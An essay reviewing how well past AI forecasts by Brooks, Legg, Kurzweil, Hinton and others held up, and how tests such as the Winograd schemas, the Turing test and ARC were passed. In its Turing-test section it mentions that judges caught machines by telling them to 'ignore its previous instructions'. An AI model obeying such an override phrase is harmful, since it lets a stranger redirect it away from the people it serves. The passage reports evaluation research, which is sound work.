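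Brooks also predicted that no robot before 2028 would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. A care robot has to support part of a person's weight and adjust its grip as the person moves, and he thinks this depends on solving basic problems of design, materials and engineering, not on machine learning. In mid-2026 he knew of no robot that could do even one of these tasks repeatedly, and marked the prediction as correct 18 months early. He did the same with his prediction about robots that carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. The food-delivery robots already in use need one person to load them, another to unload them and a third to take over remotely when something goes wrong.

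### Two features of his scoring

Eight of the 14 predictions in Brooks's AI table have only a "no earlier than" date, so they can be wrong only if the event happens before that date. Three others have only a deadline, and all three are about what academics and journalists would write. The remaining three have both dates, so they can be wrong if the achievement comes too early or too late. They cover the next big thing in AI, a conversational agent, and dexterous robot hands, the last of which Brooks expected between 2030 and 2040.

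Brooks predicted that venture capitalists would realise "no earlier than" 2021 that a good investment needs more than deep learning applied to some problem. In January 2021 he conceded that many had already realised this, and that he had been too pessimistic.

How much credit a correct "no earlier than" date deserves depends on who disagreed with it at the time. Brooks's dates for self-driving cars deserve real credit because many people expected the cars sooner. He had collected 23 forecasts by carmakers, suppliers and taxi companies, and by the start of 2024 the dates of 17 had passed without any being met. There are also competing forecasts for home robots. The head of one humanoid-robot company has predicted that its machines will be in 10% of American households by 2030.

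Brooks evidently sometimes treats these dates as estimates of when the robots will arrive, as well as lower limits. In mid-2026 he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had yet shown such a robot in a laboratory. Slow progress cannot endanger a claim that something will *not* happen before 2030. Judged as estimates, many of his dates were too early, and he has described his predictions overall as a little too optimistic. We can therefore conclude from his long run of correct marks that people who expected these robots sooner were wrong, but not much about when the robots will come.

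Brooks (2025) added a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but are not what people had promised. His main example is the driverless taxi. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that the taxi company Cruise had 1.5 workers per car, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive replied that its cars had remote help only 2 to 4% of the time, and that the staff count included people who cleaned and charged them. Still, a driverless taxi was meant to save the cost of a driver, so Brooks had good reason not to count a service that needed so many people.

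Brooks uses the category only to protect his forecasts that something would take a long time. He did not apply it to the next big thing, though that also came in an unexpected form, and out of the technology it was supposed to go beyond. When things happen in a way that nobody was promising, he wrote, "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions". Most of his remaining dates are for robots and animal-like minds, such as an AI with the ongoing existence of a mouse (no earlier than 2030) and a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog (no earlier than 2048). If a general model reaches one of these before his date, it will quite likely do so in some odd way, and he could still mark himself as right. It would be fairer to publish two marks, one for the original wording and one for the practical result.

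### Legg and Kurzweil

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had been predicting "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025" for about ten years when he gave a more precise estimate in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean of his probability distribution, with a 90% chance that AGI would come between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that sceptics would deny it had happened.

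Legg began by noting that the fastest supercomputers had improved exponentially for decades, and he expected them to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020. After that, he thought, the main problem would be finding the right algorithms. Neuroscience encouraged him, because the brain seemed to use a kind of reinforcement learning that computer scientists already understood, and leading researchers told him they would understand the brain's version within ten years. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, was much harder, and he did not expect neuroscientists to explain it in time to be useful. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce "generative models" good enough to take its place.

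*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk in which Legg cited MC-AIXI as a small example of breadth. The program had learned noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a version of Pac-Man, although its makers had not built in good strategies for any of them.

This reasoning has held up fairly well. A supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2022, two years later than Legg expected. Language models are generative models, and developers now improve them with reinforcement learning. But the techniques he named for replacing the cortex, such as deep belief networks, are not the ones that worked, and he did not foresee how much a network could learn from text alone.

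At the end of 2011, Legg also predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, researchers had trained separate systems with versions of most of these abilities. DeepMind's Gato followed in 2022. It was a single network that could chat, describe pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound. The forecast partly held up, since Legg was right that one system would combine such different abilities, but his date was more than two years too early.

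The weakest part of the 2009 forecast was its confidence. In the comments below the post, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of so narrow a range when other well-informed people disagreed, and named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with expertise in both AI and the brain. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both fields had estimates similar to his, but conceded that he might have picked a biased sample. In 2011 he told an interviewer that he saw a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, which allowed a good deal more time.

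The middle of Shane Legg's forecast has barely moved since. In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he explained why he expected AGI around 2028. In December 2025 he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. By this he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also cover exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Legg's company, Google DeepMind, also says AGI is close, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

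Legg's forecast is unusual in staying at 2028 for so long. In 2009 his average was 19 years away. Scott Alexander suspected survey respondents of giving the same number of years whenever they were asked. If Legg had done that, by 2025 he would have been forecasting 2044.

It is too early to judge the forecast. His most likely year has passed, but he gave AGI only about an even chance of arriving by now. Progress since 2009 fits his forecast better than it fits predictions that AGI would not arrive until the 2060s. The forecast may be hard to judge even in 2028, because he did not define "roughly human level" in 2009, and the standards he later set for minimal and full AGI could be easier or harder to meet than what he had in mind then.

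Since the late 1990s, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI by 2029. In 2008 he told the BBC that machines would have "the broad suppleness of human intelligence", including emotional intelligence, by 2029. He has also bet that a machine will pass the Turing test by that year.

Like Legg, Kurzweil relied on the exponential growth of computing. He calculated that ordinary computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. For the software, he expected scientists to scan the brain in ever finer detail until engineers could copy how its regions work. Legg thought Kurzweil went too far in claiming that the growth of computing was itself speeding up exponentially, though by 2009 Legg had begun to see some evidence for this in his own figures.

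Kurzweil's predicted date for human-level AI, 2029, is still three years away, and he repeated it in a 2024 book. He was mostly wrong about the method, since developers did not create language models by scanning and copying brains. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, he will have been right about the year partly for the wrong reasons, although cheap computing did matter as much as he thought.

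### Hinton on radiologists and Kai-Fu Lee on implementation

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create deep learning, made a famous forecast about a specialised system. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a conference in Toronto in 2016. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would be better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His reason was that a program could learn from far more scans than a doctor ever sees.

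Both periods have now passed. Brooks quoted the forecast in his 2025 review and wrote that the need for radiologists was greater than ever. They use deep learning to spot things they might otherwise miss, but they also work out what could have caused an unusual finding.

Hinton was right to pick radiology, which accounts for most of the AI devices on the FDA's list. But he treated one task as the whole job. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures, and most of the authorised programs perform a much narrower task, such as measuring one feature of an image. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing. Even on that reading the forecast failed, because no single program reads the whole range of images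 that a radiologist does, which shows that forecasts about narrow AI could also be too bold.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that AI had passed from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. He considered deep learning the great discovery, comparable to electricity, and expected the following years to be spent applying it in one industry after another. He concluded that plentiful data and hard-working engineers would matter more than a few brilliant researchers, and he thought this would help China.

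Lee's thesis partly held up, but it was a poor guide to where the next large gains would come from. Implementation did spread, including in hundreds of new medical devices. Lee also had a point about data, since GPT-3 came largely from applying a known design to much more of it. But he thought general AI would need a series of further breakthroughs, each at least as important as deep learning. He listed learning across many domains, understanding language and learning from a few examples among the missing abilities. Two years after his book, GPT-3 had made large advances in all three without a new discovery on that scale. Research did not become less important either. A few leading laboratories did new work to train models to follow instructions and to reason, and this changed what every company could build.

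### Verdicts

"NET" means "no earlier than".

| Forecast | Claim type | Due date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks: point solutions for a long time | Breadth | None | Failed for software, held up for robots |
| Brooks: press stories that deep learning is over | About opinion | 2020 | Partly held up |
| Brooks: next big thing beyond deep learning | Method and date | 2023 to 2027 | Date held up, method failed |
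| Brooks: conversational agent with long-term context | Date | 2025 | Partly held up |
| Brooks: lab robot that gets around any home | Date | NET 2026 | Held up |
| Brooks: the same robot as a product | Date | NET 2030 | Still open |
| Brooks: robot that helps the elderly with several tasks | Date | NET 2028 | Still open, very likely to hold up |
| Legg: proto-AGI | Breadth and date | End of 2019 | Partly held up |
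| Legg: human-level AGI | Date | Even odds by about 2028 | Still open |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | Date | 2029 | Still open |
| Kurzweil: software copied from the brain | Method | 2020s | Mostly failed |
| Hinton: deep learning better than radiologists | Date | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Failed |
| Kai-Fu Lee: from discovery to implementation | Method | None | Partly held up |

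## Tasks that were thought to require general intelligence

Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test depends on an assumption many people shared before 2020, that some tasks require general intelligence. If that were true, the first machine to do such a task would have general intelligence, and nobody would need to argue about how to define AGI. Machines have since done most of the tasks that were thought to require it, and they did some of them without anything like general intelligence.

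### The inference

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People use general intelligence to do the task.
2. There is no shortcut, so a machine would have to use general intelligence too.
3. Therefore a machine that does the task has general intelligence.

It also produces a forecast, that the task will stay out of reach until general AI arrives.

The first premise, which is about people, is often true. The second is a claim about every possible program, and people mostly believed it because they could not think of a shortcut themselves.

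A weaker version of the argument treats success as evidence, not proof. In that version, what matters is how likely a machine without general intelligence would be to succeed:

odds after = odds before × P(success | general) / P(success | not general)

Suppose you give a new machine a 10% chance of being general, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a general machine would certainly succeed at the task. If a narrow machine would have a 5% chance of succeeding, success multiplies those odds by 20 and raises the probability that the machine is general to 69%. If a narrow machine would have a 50% chance, success raises that probability only to 18%. So the value of a test depends almost entirely on how hard it is to pass without general intelligence.

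### Chess

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He expected any program that could do so to have general intelligence and be as moody as people. If asked to play, such a program might answer, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He thought real intelligence required the ability to step outside the system one is working in, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to a board game. He called this speculation and warned that his opinions might change.

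Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was an extremely narrow program. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. People may well need general intelligence to play chess at that level, but fast search let a program do it without general intelligence.

Hofstadter's forecast failed. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled after Deep Blue's win that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight. There was some evidence for his view at the time, since a search program had won a game in a 1978 match against the international master David Levy.

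Hofstadter later dismissed Deep Blue's win. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he said in an interview quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He did not think it revealed anything about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks Deep Blue explains the mind, but in making it he also conceded that winning at chess was never a sign of general intelligence. Programs that can discuss poetry arrived about 25 years after Deep Blue, and the best chess players are still programs that only play chess.

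### Ambiguous pronouns

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed an alternative to the Turing test that was meant to rule out shortcuts. The test uses pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", readers know at once that "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase.

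A program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so any rule that ignores the word that differs between the two, such as "pick the first noun", will be right half the time. The designers also rejected sentences that a program could solve by word association. They ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. They also ruled out a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because it is going "so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

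Levesque and colleagues thought that, with those precautions, a program would need background knowledge about the world to pass. In Winograd's original example, town councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councillors, and Levesque and colleagues called it "wildly implausible" that statistics about those two words could account for the switch. The strongest form of their claim was that anything that passed would almost certainly be thinking as people do, but they chose to defend a weaker one, that it would be behaving in a way we would call thinking in a person. They expected the winner to be a program with explicit knowledge of space, time, emotions and so on, but wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

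Statistical methods did work better. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly systems improved on the test. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a preliminary round of similar pronoun problems. In November 2019 a fine-tuned language model scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences, compared with about 95% for people.

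A language model can attempt these problems with nothing more than the probabilities it learned in training. The tester replaces "it" with each noun in turn and compares the results:

p("… because the trophy is too big") against p("… because the suitcase is too big")

The higher probability gives the answer. The best systems of 2019 also had extra training on thousands of similar problems.

Some of the success on the Winograd schemas came from shortcuts. One team found that word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program can choose the roof because people repair roofs far more often than trees. Another team found that scores dropped considerably when it used stricter scoring and removed other clues. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's designers and Gary Marcus, a well-known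 critic of deep learning, concluded that solving the schemas does not show common sense. They also admitted that they had assumed a machine must do a task the way people do it.

Hofstadter warned Davis in a February 2011 email that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. This was almost the opposite of what he had written about chess.

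Shortcuts explain only part of what happened. The systems that showed the large drop had been trained specifically on pronoun problems. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 88% without such training. Some of the test sentences had appeared in its training text, but leaving those out lowered the score by only a few points. It could also do many other language tasks. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that a large language model's success at the trophy sentence was not even guaranteed to be progress towards reliable common sense. In hindsight that seems too dismissive. Someone who took the test's defeat in 2019 as a sign that language models were about to become much broader would have been right, even though the models' common sense remained unreliable.

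### A photograph of a president

In *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012), Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student and later a founding member of OpenAI, chose the task of understanding why a photograph is funny, which has no multiple-choice answers. The photograph, taken in 2010, shows Barack Obama with his toe on the scale while a member of his staff weighs himself (Eversberg, 2024, *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*).

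Karpathy listed what a viewer has to know to get the joke in the photo. Several of the people are reflections in mirrors, and one of the people is Obama, recognisable from very few pixels. A foot on the scale adds to the reading, but the man being weighed can't see the foot. People care about their weight, and the others are smiling because they know what he is about to think. Karpathy mistook the setting, a volleyball team's locker room, for a hallway, so a person can get the joke without getting everything right. He judged computers to be "really, really far away" from this, and suspected that a machine might need a body and years of experience of the world to manage it.

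About ten years later, general-purpose models with no physical body could explain pictures of this kind. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 in March 2023 included a photograph of a smartphone with a bulky, outdated monitor cable plugged into it, along with the model's explanation of why that was funny. Models with this ability typically cut an image into small patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers, which the network processes much as it processes words.

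Famous photographs are poor tests of this, though. Karpathy's essay has been on the web since 2012 and explains the joke in detail, so a model may have read the answer, and a new photograph would be a better test. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of AI, on six tasks that included describing images. Judges tried to tell the responses of 636 people from those of 37 AI systems. As the title indicates, the gap was narrowing but had not closed.

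The inference that a system able to do this task would be general held up better than the same inference about chess. Narrow captioning programs existed by 2015, including one Karpathy built, but they named people and objects and did not explain jokes. The first systems that could do what he described were models that could also do many unrelated things. "Really, really far away" is too vague to assess as a prediction of when this would happen. His suspicion that a machine would need a body turned out to be wrong for understanding photographs, though it may still prove correct for robots.

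### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation should count as intelligent. Many people have treated his test as the ultimate general task, since a judge can ask about anything. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass it by 2029. The $20,000 stakes will go to a charity of the winner's choice (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience, which a machine could not convincingly fake.

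The two men made the test much stricter than most, as Kurzweil (2002) explains in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

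The ranking requirement is harder to meet than it looks. A machine exactly as convincing as the people would be equally likely to finish first, second, third or last, so it would pass only about half the time, or somewhat more because ties count in its favour.

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran an easier version for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and first released their results in 2025. A person exchanged messages with a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The 284 participants, who were students and paid online workers, played 1,023 games. Some models got only basic instructions to pass as human. Others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

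| Machine | Persona | How often people chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | Not applicable | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

If participants choose the AI as the human at least 50% of the time, they are no better than chance at picking out the real human. They chose GPT-4.5 more than half the time, so they picked it more often than the real human. Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with a fixed 15 minutes per game, and participants chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

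A general-purpose model therefore passed, but the table shows that the test did not measure generality. GPT-4o could write code and translate between dozens of languages, but it did no better than ELIZA, which follows a short list of rules for turning a user's statements into questions. Some participants judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without adding to its knowledge, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. Participants mostly made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning.

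Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style cannot be the whole explanation, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying. They are right, and a program such as ELIZA could not do this. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures likeness to humans more than intelligence. In 1950 a machine would have struggled to seem human mainly because it lacked intelligence, but by 2025 it could also fail by knowing too much.

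None of this settles the bet, which runs until the end of 2029. In the longer experiment, a typical conversation had 22 messages, and at that pace one of the bet's two-hour interviews would have about 175. The bet's judges may also be better at finding machines than the experiment's participants were. The participants who did best typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few people thought to do either. Kurzweil has been strict about the standard himself, and declined to claim victory in 2014 when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test.

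He still looks likely to win. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) put the question to forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who have since given him an 85% chance. If he wins, he will have been right about when a machine would pass. His rules also assume that passing demonstrates human-level intelligence, and the persona results are a good reason to doubt that it does.

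### ARC

François Chollet tried to solve the problem of shortcuts by changing what a test measures. A developer can buy skill at a task with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice, so in 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weighting, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

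A child who learns a new game in ten minutes scores well on this measure, but a chess engine scores badly because its designers gave it the rules and it needed millions of games to become good.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver has to work out the rule from a few examples. An invented puzzle in the same style shows how this works, with R for red, B for blue and a dot for an empty square:

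```
     Example 1                Example 2                  Test
. B . .    . . . .      R . . B    R B . .      R R R R    ? ? ? ?
. . . B -> . B . .      R . . . -> R . . .      . . . . -> ? ? ? ?
. B . .    . B . B      R . B B    R B B .      B . . B    ? ? ? ?
R R R R    R R R R      R . . .    R . . .      B . . .    ? ? ? ?
```

Both examples fit the rule that blue squares move towards the red bar until something stops them. The first example would also fit a rule that blue squares fall, but in the second they slide left. In the test the bar is at the top, so the squares move up, and the second row of the answer is "B . . B". The puzzle requires only basic ideas about objects and movement, and practice on other puzzles does not reveal the rule.

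Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to handle ARC. He thought it was more promising to have a computer search for a short program that turns each input into its output. He believed that a machine that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations. His argument is a careful version of the old inference, with a much better defence of the second premise.

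| Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Winner of the 2020 contest | About 20% |
| | OpenAI's o3, December 2024 | 76%, or 88% with far more computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Winner of the 2025 contest | 24% |
| | Winner of the 2026 contest | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 63% |
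| | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own memory settings | 99.9% |

Chollet's expectation partly held up. Scaling alone barely improved language models' scores on the first version of ARC, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. Scores jumped with o3, which was trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning and used a great deal of computation on each puzzle. But o3 was still a deep network and a general model, although its training data included many of ARC's public practice puzzles.

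Specialised systems were enough for the second version of the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's contest entry scored 91.25% in December 2026 and that three other teams passed 85%. The entries had to run offline, and some used test-time adaptation, which adjusts the system on each new puzzle before it answers. They are good at learning new rules, but only for coloured grids, so a specialised system can also pass a test of efficient learning.

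ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people new to the game.

Some of the low early scores came from the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, it finished all six levels. Zeng and colleagues had the same model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised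 the model's score on the public games from 13% to 95%.

GPT-6 Astra needed no such help with writing programs. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, had guessed before the launch that people would still need fewer actions than AI, even after AI could finish the games. Six months later, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles.

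ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most jobs. Chollet's formula also counts what the player knew beforehand, which is another reason for caution. Astra needed little experience of each game, but it had learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

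Even so, this case supports the inference better than the other four. A general-purpose model did the task by working out unfamiliar rules, which is what Chollet wanted to test.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter had strongly criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, but in an interview released in June 2023 he said that his core beliefs about minds and machines were collapsing, and that he found this traumatic. He had come to think the human mind was less mysterious and less complex than he had believed when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* contains long extracts from the interview and notes that he had expressed similar worries in private since at least 2014.

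He was especially surprised that "deep thinking" could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction, because he had long believed that a mind needs loops. A reader replied under the post that some transformers are mathematically equivalent to networks with loops. Every language model that writes text also has a simpler loop, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next one.

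Hofstadter changed his mind in response to a series of advances. He described machines getting better at chess and Go, then at translation, then at answering difficult questions and writing poetry. The chess and Go programs were narrow, but one model could do the other three tasks. Doing all three is much stronger evidence of generality than doing any one of them, as long as each task would need its own shortcut. If a narrow system had a 50% chance of finding a shortcut for each of five unrelated tasks, it would have only about a 3% chance of finding all five (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

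A single method that works for translation, programming, exam questions and unfamiliar games is already most of what people before 2020 meant by general AI. This is true despite the objection that the tasks may share a shortcut, since learning to predict text helps with all of them.

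## The dispute over whether existing methods would be enough

By 2018 researchers had most of the techniques that would later produce general-purpose models, but they disagreed about whether those techniques would be enough for general AI. Some thought neural networks lacked abilities that more data and computing power would never provide, so general AI would need new ideas. Others expected to achieve it by extending existing methods. Those methods have since achieved much more than the first group expected, though developers combined them in ways that neither group described.

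### The case for new ideas

In *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus made the best-known case that new ideas were needed. He described deep learning as a statistical technique for classifying patterns that works well when data is plentiful and the test cases resemble the training examples. He thought researchers should keep using it but would have to add other techniques to reach general AI.

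Many of Marcus's complaints go back to an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small neural networks to copy a number, so that an input of 12 should give an output of 12. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input and one output for each digit, and trained the networks only on even numbers. They learned to copy these, and some even numbers they had not seen, but they got every odd number wrong, turning 15 into 14, for example. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the training had never required the networks to switch on the last output. A person would see the rule and apply it to any number. Marcus concluded that neural networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond the range those examples cover.

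Marcus's main remedy was a hybrid in which neural networks would handle perception and symbolic programs would handle reasoning. In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules about symbols, such as f = ma, which gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, wanted machines to have knowledge of physics and psychology similar to that of babies. Babies expect objects to be solid and to go on existing, and they understand that other people have goals. A child who watches an expert play a new video game therefore assumes that the character on the screen wants something, and soon works out which objects are good and which are bad. Lake and colleagues also wanted machines to build models of cause and effect, to make new ideas out of familiar parts, and to get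 better at learning as they learned more tasks. In their view, deep learning treated intelligence as prediction, while human thought was mainly about explanation.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" (2016) was more open to neural networks than Marcus was. It listed abilities that machines would need, and said future networks might have them built in or might learn them from related tasks. GPT-3 later did something close to the latter when it picked up new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, which nobody had programmed it to do. The paper's list has held up better than its expectation that machines would have to go beyond the engineering trends of 2016 to gain these abilities.

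Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI and start the annual conferences on it, went further. He argued that building a general system is a different kind of problem from building a narrow one, so improvements to narrow systems would not add up to general intelligence. His own design, OpenCog, stored knowledge in one large web of linked concepts. Separate components for logical inference, evolving small programs and directing attention worked on that web, and Goertzel expected each to help when another got stuck. Many others at those conferences also favoured such designs.

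Goertzel's claim has proved wrong about breadth. The first systems to do many unrelated tasks well came from enlarging a narrow system that predicted the next word, and OpenCog had produced nothing comparable by then. His claim could still be right about AGI if language models turn out to lack something that only a deliberate design can supply.

### The case for extending existing methods

OpenAI's (2015) prediction was almost the opposite of Goertzel's. Its founding statement described AI systems as impressive but narrow, and predicted that researchers would "keep whittling away at their constraints". It said that in the extreme case the systems would match people at virtually every intellectual task, but gave no date.

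OpenAI's reason was that deep learning had begun to succeed in many fields at once. Engineers no longer had to write a new algorithm for each problem, because a network could become many different algorithms depending on its data. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman likewise wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that a small, simple set of tools had produced steady progress across many domains. Within five years, OpenAI's prediction had held up for breadth in language, though its extreme case is still open.

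In November 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued more cautiously that there was a more than 10% chance that someone would build "prosaic AGI", a machine that could replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He noted that over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with a lot of data and computation had done surprisingly well against methods that required an understanding of how to think. He saw no convincing argument that they would stop short of general intelligence.

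Christiano was trying to persuade safety researchers to prepare for this kind of AI, so he only had to show that it was a serious possibility. His estimate of "more than 10%" deserves less credit than a confident forecast would, but events since 2016 would have surprised him less than someone who dismissed the idea. He also thought developers would most likely train such a machine by reinforcement learning, but they trained language models mainly to predict text and added reinforcement learning later.

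Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, based his argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) on a pattern he saw repeatedly in the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps for a while. Then progress slows, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. In chess, deep search defeated programs that encoded human understanding of the game. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

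Sutton thought researchers kept making this mistake because a project lasts only a few years. Over that time the available computation hardly changes, so adding human knowledge to a program looks like the best way to improve it. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes so much cheaper that general methods work better. He named search and learning as two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation, and advised researchers to build into their programs only the means of discovering things.

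The weakness of Sutton's argument is that it does not show how much built-in structure is too much. Marcus cited convolution, a constraint on image networks that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, as a rare case of useful prior knowledge in deep learning, while Sutton treated it as nearly the only built-in structure that modern vision systems still needed. Later image models dropped most of it, which favours Sutton, but nobody could have predicted that from his essay.

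The essay has held up well as a forecast about method. General language models overtook most of the systems that linguists and engineers had designed for particular language tasks. Sutton himself, however, objected in a 2025 interview that language models learn from what people have written instead of from their own experience, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

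None of these three texts claimed that making networks larger would be enough. The pseudonymous writer Gwern describes that bolder view in *Scaling Hypothesis* and attributes it to a few early neural network researchers and some more recent ones. On this view, intelligence is just simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a very large scale. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need". They may well be right, but their argument does not refute OpenAI's statement, Christiano or Sutton.

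### LeCun and learning by prediction

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, belonged to neither side. In a talk at the end of 2016, he compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning was nearly all of the cake, supervised learning, which uses examples that people have labelled, was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. LeCun later preferred the term "self-supervised", because the system creates its own training tasks by hiding part of the data and predicting it from the rest.

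LeCun based his view on how much information each kind of training provides. A reward at the end of a game provides a few bits, a label provides between ten and ten thousand, and predicting the next frame of a video can provide millions without any labelling. Like Marcus, he thought the standard training of the time was not enough, but he expected the solution to be another way of training neural networks.

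In 2018 Marcus was not convinced that training networks to predict video frames would be enough. He wrote that such networks would still need a great deal of data, and he saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". GPT-2, released a year later, was trained to predict words instead. Marcus turned out to be wrong about open-ended inference but largely right about interpretability and debuggability.

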